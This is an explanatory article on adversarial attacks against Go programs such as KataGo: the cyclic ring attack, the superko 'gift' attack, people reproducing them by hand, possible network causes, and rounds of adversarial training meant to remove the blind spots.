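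Most of the games ended with large margins. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up much of the board to create the ring, so it has little left if the capture fails.

Search protects KataGo to some extent. The researchers took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five positions from games that it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

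The adversary had partly adapted to KataGo's search by closing its traps longer before the capture. In a sample of 25 wins by an earlier version against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. A longer gap means KataGo has to search further ahead to detect the danger.

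Search may also improve KataGo's judgement less than the fall in the adversary's win rate suggests. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, in some cases because it wrongly expected KataGo to leave the ring undefended. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

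More search is not a practical solution. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many in its matches against professionals.

Finding the attack took a lot of computation. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100 GPU, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of this went to running KataGo's searches in the later stages of the curriculum, and the adversary trained on fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

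Go players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. They also tried simple strategies written by hand, such as mirroring KataGo's moves or playing at random around the edge, and none worked well once KataGo had 4 visits. The ring is easy to see through, but it took a large automated search to find a reliable way to use it.

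### A novice beat the adversary, and a strong amateur beat KataGo

Two members of the team played games by hand. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary, and Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo.

According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Wang won his two games against the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

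These results complete a loop in which KataGo beats strong players, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, which was still predicting KataGo's moves when it played people. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also struggled against some other versions of KataGo.

The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available on KGS at the time. In the other game he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

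He then gave the same bot three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. A top professional with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues describe the KataGo game. By move 36, he had placed the group that KataGo would surround. At move 95, he created a position where KataGo's best move, by normal standards, was to fill the gap in its ring. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. By move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board, and it resigned.

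The attack takes some skill because the attacker has to build the inner group, surround the ring before KataGo reacts, and keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine as saying that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains the attack to other players, advises them to start filling the ring's liberties even if they seem certain to lose the race, because the program will often play elsewhere while they catch up.

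Pelrine was testing his own team's discovery, but other people have since reproduced it. Players have used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

### Why the attack transfers better through people

The adversary itself did much worse against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. FAR AI's *Transfer* lists settings of up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo, which should make both programs stronger than any human.

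These rates are low for an attack but high for a player at a beginner's level, since even the best professionals almost never beat these programs. The adversary finished two of its listed wins over Leela Zero with every point on the board. The unmodified adversary also won 2.5% of its games against a later Go program with a different type of network, according to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*.

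Wu thinks the transfer rate was low because the adversary had memorised the habits of one victim, not because the other programs judge rings better than KataGo does. When he put test positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, he found that all of them badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo did.

The adversary is losing while it builds its trap, and many ordinary moves by the opponent would ruin the trap by accident. The adversary learned sequences in which KataGo happens not to play those moves. Another program may miss the danger just as completely but escape because it chooses a different move among several that seem equally good.

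Wu also noticed that after the adversary has gained a winning position, it often plays moves that should let the ring escape, sometimes several times in one game. KataGo seldom exploits these mistakes, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. A different program may find the right reply by chance, without recognising the threat.

The adversary's results against different versions of KataGo fit this explanation. The passing adversary at one point beat an older KataGo network more than 90% of the time, but as it trained against the newest network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

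Most people are much less reliable than the adversary at building the ring, because they have not practised against one program over a million games. But Wu observed that once they reach a winning position, they usually close every escape route, including those KataGo would have missed. Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, using a method he had learned from games against KataGo.

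## Why KataGo misjudges circular groups

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge circular groups much as KataGo does. Different people built these programs, so the cause is probably something they share. All four use convolutional neural networks and learned by playing themselves. David Wu's explanation draws on both facts, but later experiments support what he says about the training games better than what he says about the network.

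### Counting liberties along a row

Each layer of a convolutional network calculates new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information can travel only one point per layer this way, so the network needs many layers to combine facts from opposite ends of a large group. KataGo's network also summarises some information over the whole board, but the summary does not show which stones belong to the same group.

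In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu describes a simple way for such a network to count liberties. The network passes a running total along the connected stones in every direction, adding the liberties that each stone touches. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and touches one liberty, it passes a total of four to the west.

In the diagram below, the letters are black stones, O is White and the dots are empty.

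```
O  .  O  .  O  .  O
O  A  B  C  D  E  O
O  O  O  O  O  O  O
```

The row has three liberties, above A, C and E. The total going east is 1 when it leaves A and B, and 2 when it leaves C and D. E's own liberty then brings it to 3. C receives a total of 1 from each side, and its own liberty makes 3. Every stone has the right count after at most four steps. Further steps change nothing, because nothing arrives from beyond the ends of the row. The method also works for a group with branches, as long as no branch leads back into the group.

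### The same method on a ring

The 20-stone ring in the earlier diagram also has three liberties, a, b and c. Take the stone in the middle of its top side, which touches none of them. Going clockwise, the ring stone next to b is 5 steps away, the one next to c is 8 and the one next to a is 12. Going the other way, the distances are 8 for a, 12 for c and 15 for b. The count at the top stone then develops like this:

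| Steps | Count | What has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | b |
| 8 | 3 | a and c |
| 12 | 5 | a and c again, from the opposite sides |
| 15 | 6 | b again, from the opposite side |
| 35 | 12 | everything again, after another lap |

The count is correct after eight steps, but the totals keep circulating. By step 35, a group with three liberties appears to have twelve, which would make it safe in most fights. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, so information can go around a ring of this size more than once. If one of the black stones that touch no liberty were white, the ring would be a bent row and the method would again count three.

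To count the liberties of a circular group correctly, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted. The same problem occurs in programs that follow connections between points. A program that doesn't mark the points it has visited can handle branching structures but fails when the connections form a loop.

Wu is more than 70% confident that this is broadly what happens in KataGo. The example above is much tidier than a trained network, though, and nobody has found these running totals inside KataGo. The simplest version of the idea also has a problem. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo's code calculates liberty counts and gives them to the network as inputs, so the network does not have to work out a group's current liberties. It still has to judge whether the group can make eyes or gain liberties later, and a method that adds things up along the stones could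 go wrong in the same way. When Wu later wrote training positions involving rings, he varied both the number of liberties and the number of eyes that look false but are real.

### How seldom large rings occur

Training favours a more complicated method only if it improves the network's predictions often enough. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers can take in the whole shape. But Wu estimates that a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason arises in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The shortcut therefore works in more than 99.9% of games, and a better method would use up some of the network's capacity for almost no gain.

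Self-play may even reinforce the mistake. If both sides rate a circular group as safe, neither has much reason to attack it, so it will usually survive, and the value head will learn from a result that agrees with the rating.

When KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions that already contained rings, the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu infers that rings must previously have appeared in a much smaller share of games.

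The adversary learned to capture rings reliably with a convolutional network far smaller than KataGo's, after playing many games in which rings decided the result. This skill is narrower than the ability to judge any ring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings too. But a convolutional network can evidently learn a good deal about rings if it trains on enough of them.

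### Breaking the ring

Wu also edited positions in which KataGo had misjudged a ring, so that the surrounding stones were no longer connected in a ring. He kept the group in the middle surrounded and preserved the other features that mattered to the fight. Across many positions, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. This happened whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or between the ring and the group inside it.

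*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had expressed doubt that miscounting fully explains the errors, since KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his view. KataGo succeeds on those problems but fails when there is a large ring, so the ring itself seems to cause the errors.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits and then looked at the network's activations, the numbers its layers calculate for a given position. They built three pairs of positions in which changing the colour of one or two stones, or moving one stone by a single point, broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. They made one pair by hand, took one from a game Pelrine's team played against KataGo and based one on a game by the adversary. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently,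 although a human player would treat them as practically identical.

Each layer has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the activations for the ring and the broken ring were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels differed in all three pairs, though less strongly in the one where the ring really was safe. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

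A later version of the network, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the attacked version in the same channels at layer 26 that changed when the ring was broken. This suggests that these channels have something to do with the error.

This still does not show that the error starts at layer 26. When Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of the network, the ones with ring training began to differ clearly from the others at around layer 21, so layer 26 may only be where an earlier mistake becomes most visible. That the difference appears late fits Wu's hypothesis, because information needs many layers to travel round a large ring, but it would also fit most other explanations. The comparison also covers only a few positions and does not show what the channels represent.

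A more direct test would copy the values of these channels from the broken ring into the network while it evaluates the intact one. If the evaluation then changed, the channels would be part of the cause. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or any step-by-step account of how KataGo evaluates a ring. In 2023 the researcher Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, thought it was probably not hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. She added that a group that had looked at a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

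### Why search cannot repair the evaluation

More search helps only if it reaches a position that the network judges correctly, and with circular groups such positions usually come just before the capture.

Suppose the search has examined 1,000 positions after some move. In 990 of them the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning, and in the other 10 the search has found the capture and the game is lost. The average is still 98%. It will then fall quickly, because the search will examine the adversary's capturing moves more often. But until the search finds the capture, the estimates don't direct it toward those moves, and KataGo's policy network is unlikely to give much probability to filling the liberties of a group that seems safe.

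Even short traps can therefore take a great deal of search. Wang and colleagues examined six positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, in which the capture came only three moves after the last chance to save the ring:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 of 6 |

In the remaining position, 2.5 million visits were enough, after a million had failed. Longer traps are much harder to find, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. If each side has three plausible moves per turn, finding a capture two moves further away takes about nine times as much work.

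### A Go program without convolutions

If convolution caused the error, a different kind of network should avoid it. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention, which lets every part of the input draw on every other part directly, so information about one side of a ring does not have to travel round it point by point. Wu wrote in 2023 that he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

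Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by replacing the convolutional core of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images that divides its input into small patches. They kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and search. The new network had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself, over the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 chip. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players when it used 32,768 visits per move.

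That estimate is based on both matches against KataGo and games against people. FAR AI's page *Vision transformer* describes three games against professionals, in which the program had 65,536 visits per move. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Three games are weak evidence on their own, but the program also became one of the top-ranked players on the KGS server.

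The cyclic attack still worked against the transformer. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, using much the same method he had used against KataGo.

In the longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same self-play method. The adversary that had adapted to the transformer beat this network too, so the attack was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust, but the difference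 seems small.

Tseng and colleagues argue that if 16 layers were too few for a transformer to analyse a ring that covers much of the board, smaller boards should help. But the adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and the researchers constructed an 11-by-11 position in which the transformer, using 512 visits, badly misjudged a ring. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

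The more important limitation is that the transformer had little training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network in the original attack had received the equivalent of 21,681 V100 days, almost 40 times as much as the transformer. The adversary's training, including what it had learned from KataGo, took more than four times as much computing as the transformer's. The experiment shows that rings can fool a strong transformer, but not that a transformer trained as much as KataGo would be equally easy to beat.

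Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the vulnerability. The transformer also fails on rings, so convolution is clearly not necessary for it. But KataGo might still fail because it double-counts, and the transformer might have learned a different shortcut that fails on the same shapes. Training put little pressure on either network to learn a better method, since large rings are rare whichever network is playing.

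### A hybrid network

A mixture of the two designs has done better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) present ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Convolution is meant to pick up local detail, and attention to connect it across the board. On a full-sized board, they compared a hybrid of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks.

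Each network played 30 games against the original cyclic adversary from each of 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid. The hybrid's results varied a lot with the opening: the attack failed in all 30 games from one and succeeded in 15 of 30 from another.

Ju and colleagues also tested both networks' predictions of who would own the stones in each ring at the end of the game, on a scale from 1 for Black to −1 for White. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, meaning undecided, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid's was 1.07, much lower but no better than predicting 0 every time. The hybrid's error varied widely between games, from below 0.1 in four of the 24 to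 above 2 in another four.

These results probably overstate how robust the hybrid is, because nobody retrained the adversary against it. The transformer of Tseng and colleagues also looked fairly safe until the adversary adapted. Ju and colleagues published maps of the hybrid's attention, which are the closest there is to newer interpretability work on this problem. One map highlights the white stones that survive to the end of the game, even though they are scattered across the board. But these maps are selected examples, and they do not explain why the hybrid judges some rings well and others badly.

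### Self-play or deep learning in general

Having ruled out convolution as the cause, Tseng and colleagues see two remaining candidates, AlphaZero-style self-play training and deep learning more generally. They lean towards self-play. A program that only plays opponents as strong as itself that judge positions the same way may have little reason to explore unusual positions, and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

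Other gaps in these programs fit this account. Ryan Li's win over the transformer came from a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which several Go programs play badly. KataGo plays it better because its developers added such positions to its training by hand. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions of this kind, and the transformer had no access to them. Wang and colleagues also built a strange position that Black can always win by reconnecting whichever groups White tries to separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

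However, the ResTNet experiment gives reason to doubt that self-play is essential. Both of its full-board networks learned from a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, without self-play. The convolutional one still misjudged most of the rings. It was a much weaker player than KataGo, so the comparison is rough, but self-play cannot have caused its mistakes. Ju and colleagues suspect that self-play would make their hybrid more robust. Large rings hardly ever appear in either human games or self-play games.

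A reader of the essay Wu commented on argued that self-play and the network's design could both be at fault. Suppose a network cannot recognise rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it might learn to avoid them there, and the adversary would move to the top right. While adapting to that, the network might forget what it had learned about the top left. More self-play would then repeat the cycle, because the network could never learn a response that works everywhere. This is only a thought experiment, but it explains how a limit on what a network can represent could keep self-play from converging.

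Rarity cannot be the whole explanation either. People seldom meet large rings, yet amateurs handle them easily because they can trace a group around once and stop where they started. They can apply what they know about ordinary groups to rings, which the transformer, the network trained on human games, and KataGo mostly fail to do.

Language models provide weak evidence that neural networks in general have trouble with connected groups. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell if a move puts a group in atari (leaves it with exactly one liberty). In pairs of slightly different positions where the same move gave atari in only one, the model was right about both in only 14.6% of pairs and answered "atari" for both in 58.1%. Part of the difficulty may be identifying larger connected groups and tracking their liberties. But this model makes elementary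 mistakes that KataGo does not, so its errors may have little to do with KataGo's.

The evidence best fits a combination of causes. The training games contain too few large rings, and the networks generalise too poorly from ordinary groups to make up for it. Convolution may make the problem somewhat worse. Rarity is probably not the only cause, because versions of KataGo that had trained on many rings still lost to new variations that would be no harder for a person who could handle the old ones.

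## Attempts to remove the blind spot

If KataGo misjudges rings mainly because they rarely appear in its training games, training on more of them should help. David Wu began doing this in December 2022, and it stopped the original adversary. But new adversaries trained against the improved networks still beat them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* covers three defences: Wu's training, a more intensive version of it, and the transformer that also lost to ring attacks.

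Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system. An attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo already plays far better than any person. Image classifiers trained to resist attacks often get slightly worse at classifying ordinary images, but Tseng and colleagues point out that in Go, resisting attacks does not in principle conflict with playing well. Developers also knew exactly which attack they had to stop, and a person can explain the defence to a novice.

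### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways. None requires a Go program never to lose, since a strong enough opponent can beat any program.

Human robustness means that nobody can lead the program into a losing blunder that a person would avoid. The formal definition uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who may hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer chooses when the person takes over because the person would otherwise need to know the program's weaknesses in advance. The better result must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but could happen to spoil a cyclic attack.

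Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate, such as half the time, without using more computation per move than the program does. Finding the true minimum would mean trying every possible method, so a successful attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than the computation used to train that adversary. For a win rate of half, the minimum also can't exceed the computation used to train the program, because repeating that training would produce an equally strong opponent. An adversary's training computation is therefore useful to report as a percentage of the program's.

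Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. A good baseline is how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with fixed search. If it needs more extra search to beat a weak, strange opponent than to beat its copy, search corrects the program's mistakes poorly.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

At first, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. Go players online then found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added these too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

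By May 2023 the network defended well against the adversary it had learned from. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that it won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) even without search, whereas the version from before the ring training had lost every game. The researchers then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps, about a third of the number it had already completed. The adversary then won 188 of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

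The same thing happened with two later networks. Each row below gives the results of the adversary trained to beat that network:

| KataGo network | Ring training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
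| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

At least part of the rise across the last three rows comes from a better adversary, so the rise does not show that ring training was making KataGo worse. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. All three later networks held up better than the one in the first row, especially when they searched a lot.

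Tseng and colleagues suspect that ring training also narrowed the range of attacks that work. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training in February 2024. At 4,096 visits, that adversary's win rate fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 network.

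The researchers trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. This took the equivalent of 293 days on a V100 chip, less than 1% of the computation used to train the network. Including the earlier runs it built on, the adversary's training used about 9% as much computation as the network's. The adversary won with a larger, oblong ring.

Kellin Pelrine also repeated the new attacks by hand, though with more difficulty than in 2023. According to FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first of these shapes. In several failed attempts, he built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo saved it in time. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones attached to the ring, which would have been a sensible move even if he weren't targeting the ring. KataGo gave up the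 tail. It could still have saved the ring on its next move by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere.

The larger ring was easier for him. He beat the same network with it at 4,096 visits on his third try.

None of these networks is human-robust. The groups inside the rings have few liberties and no way to gain more, so an amateur playing KataGo's side could capture them before losing the ring.

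### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, hoping that further training would lead to a different attack. With 6% as much training as its victim, the new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

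The simplified position below shows the trick. KataGo is X, the adversary is O, and the bottom row is the edge of the board.

```
X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X
X  X  O  O  O  O  O  X
X  a  X  b  O  .  O  X
```

The adversary's group has one eye, at the dot, so it is dead. KataGo could leave the group alone or connect at a to make sure it stays dead. Instead it plays b, and the adversary captures two stones by playing a.

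The adversary's new stone at a has only one liberty, the crossing between a and b where KataGo's first stone used to be. KataGo can't recapture by playing there, because that would recreate the board from before KataGo played b. The positional superko rule prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that repeats an earlier board position. The adversary then fills the crossing, so its group has a second eye at b and is alive.

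KataGo would gain nothing from this exchange even if the recapture were legal, because the board would be back where it started. KataGo also trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid.

*Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept doing so in two parts of the board. At move 344 the gift revived a dead group. At move 366 KataGo made the same mistake on the other side of the board, which lost it the game. The final margin was 10.5 points.

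The network's raw predictions for such positions did not change when Wu switched to a different superko rule. The network apparently ignores the rule, which is irrelevant in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, but the stones are usually played in a different order, so the recapture does not repeat an earlier position. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those cases.

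This resembles his explanation of the ring errors, in which a shortcut that nearly always works fails in a rare situation. But the gift is a much shallower mistake. Its consequences appear two or three moves later, so a little more search usually finds them, and the adversary's win rate drops quickly above 512 visits. Pelrine managed the attack by hand only when KataGo used one visit per move, meaning no search. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones.

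The adversary used 600 visits in these matches and KataGo 512, but it did not need the extra search to win. The same was true of two later adversaries whose attacks also fade when the victim searches more. With 64 visits against the victims' 512, the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

In February 2024, Wu also added positions from the gift attack. The gift adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

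### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Rings made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training, because Wu also had to keep the program strong for ordinary users. Tseng and colleagues devoted a larger share of training to the attack. They took the 2022 network, which had no ring training, and had it play 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the improved network and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this for nine rounds without choosing any positions by hand.

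Each victim was soon winning more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and it still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But few victims reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terribly by ordinary standards.

The ninth victim then faced an adversary trained specifically to beat it. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had received 26% as much computation as the victim, counting everything on both sides, including the original adversary's training and, for the victim, the computation used to train the adversaries it practised on. The last round of attack training alone used about 4% as much computation as the victim's total.

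All nine adversaries attacked rings of stones. One put a very large group inside the ring. Others claimed some territory first and let the victim cut off part of it, which became the inner group. The last used a tiny diamond of stones with a square ring around it. A person who could beat one of these attacks would almost certainly beat them all, but what the victims learned about one variation carried over poorly to the next.

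The defence also seems to have reduced playing strength somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the ninth victim lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it came from. Some of the decline may be unrelated to the adversaries, since the researchers switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

### Attackers who had not followed the training

The adversary in the last round had an unusual advantage because it had practised against every earlier version of its victim. An outside attacker would normally see only the finished program. To imitate this, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the ninth victim alone, starting again from the early version of the adversary that did not yet attack rings.

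This adversary also learned to capture rings. It got the victim to build them partly out of bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones separated by a gap. An opponent normally cannot cut a bamboo joint, because blocking one crossing in the gap leaves the other open. The adversary surrounded the ring and threatened to cut one of the joints. The victim connected the joint, which left the whole ring one move from capture. The victim could have escaped by capturing any of several adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

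With less than 5% of the victim's training, the adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. Another adversary started from the finished cyclic attack and passed on its first few turns. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The nine rounds therefore gave real protection against outside adversaries, at least when the program searched thoroughly. It is hard to tell how much protection they gave, because progress in this kind of training is uneven. The original adversary's win rate had also jumped after a long stall. The adversary from the ninth round can beat this victim at 65,536 visits, even though it never trained against more than 512.

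### What attacks and defences cost

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days, 18 times the 282 it took to train the victims. In the fourth round, the victim took 8 V100 days to train and the adversary took 1,195.

Training a program to resist a known attack takes little compute, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers still have the advantage. A defender who works this way must also spend compute finding the attacks first. An attacker needs only one attack that the defender has missed, and can look for it after the program's release, when the program no longer changes.

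An attacker needs to find an attack only once, since a person like Pelrine can then repeat it by hand. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the project, claims only that the defences make new attacks harder to find and that finding them takes more computation than against an undefended KataGo.

### A finite list or an endless supply

These results could mean that KataGo has a finite number of flaws, which enough adversarial training would remove. They could also mean that the flaws will never run out, either because there is always another to find or because retraining creates new ones.

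Several results support the view that the list of successful attacks is finite. KataGo's trainers taught it to resist every particular attack they showed it, usually with little effort. The victims in the nine rounds also kept their earlier defences as they learned new ones, so they did not cycle through the same weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

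Other results suggest that the supply of blind spots is endless. If adversarial training were working through a short list, each new attack should be harder to find than the last. This may be happening at high visits, but it was not at 256 visits, where the fresh adversary was beating the ninth victim in over 60% of games after 500 V100 days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo. The gift attack also shows that the list would have to contain more than rings. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the release note for a version specialised in small boards, hints that retraining moves blind spots around, warning of "randomly different blind spots and quirks". But the warning is about a small proportion of variations that the new network may judge less well than the main one, a much smaller flaw than losing reliably to a beginner's strategy.

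Wu's comments on these experiments help explain why both readings seem plausible. He says the number of kinds of ring fight is combinatorially large. The ring can be big or small, with a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may or may not be racing an outside group for liberties, each group can have many or few liberties, and there can be a ring within the ring. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 kinds. An adversary finds one or two that work, more or less by accident, and has no reason to look for others.

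If the list contains many thousands of attacks, the failure of nine rounds is little evidence about whether it is finite, because those rounds tried perhaps a dozen of them. Clearing the list one attack at a time would also be hopeless in practice, and the list would look endless to anyone with a realistic budget.

But Wu adds that ordinary races between groups come in just as many varieties, and KataGo handles most of those well. It learned general rules for them from self-play, where they are common, without being trained on a catalogue of examples. Rings are uncommon in self-play, and Wu thinks this leaves "tons of flaws", including some in positions that people find simple.

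This suggests that the flaws with rings might disappear together if KataGo were trained on enough rings of enough different kinds. Neither experiment provided both the quantity and the variety. Wu's positions were varied but made up well under 1% of games. The nine rounds used a much larger share, but each adversary kept repeating one pattern. I think the list of ring flaws is probably finite and would end once the network learned the general rule, though nobody has shown that it would learn it. Even then, the gift attack suggests that KataGo might still have other blind spots.

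### Untested remedies

Finding attacks took about 95% of the computation in the nine rounds, so a method that needed less computation to find them would allow training on far more. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training, which skips the search for actual moves. The trainer instead alters the network's internal activations until the network makes a mistake, then trains it to play well despite such changes. This could cover many weaknesses at once, but some of the altered states might not correspond to any position that could occur on a board.

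Another suggestion is to train a population of strategies. In one such method, policy-space response oracles, the trainer keeps a growing collection of players, repeatedly trains a new one to beat a mixture of the others, and adds it to the collection. The nine rounds of adversarial training were a narrow version of this, with a single line of adversaries descended from one attack. A more varied population might discover attacks like the cyclic one without anyone pointing to them. DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Stratego with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, shows that this aim is realistic in very large games, but not that the resulting program would withstand a dedicated adversary at Go.

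The program could also keep learning after its release. A program that detected the same odd pattern across many games, or updated after each loss, would be harder to practise against than a fixed one. This seems feasible, because victims in the nine rounds learned to handle a known attack within days of V100 time. It would help less against an attacker who practises privately on a downloaded copy and needs to win only once.

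### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have reduced the problem but have not announced a complete fix. Wu titled a 2023 post about the ring training "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now", and his later comments are no more confident. The release notes for versions 1.15.1 (July 2024) through 1.16.5 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) mention no fix for rings.

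Since October 2025, KataGo has had one feature for blind spots in general, an experimental memory for evaluations that users can switch on when analysing games. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, and then steps back, the program is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. This helps a person who already suspects where the mistake is, but it would do little for KataGo in a match, where nobody guides it to the missed move.

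KataGo's training continues on volunteers' computers. By mid-2026, its training site listed about 95 million training games, with about 133,000 added in one week. If a few tenths of a percent of games still start from ring positions, only a few hundred of that week's games did.

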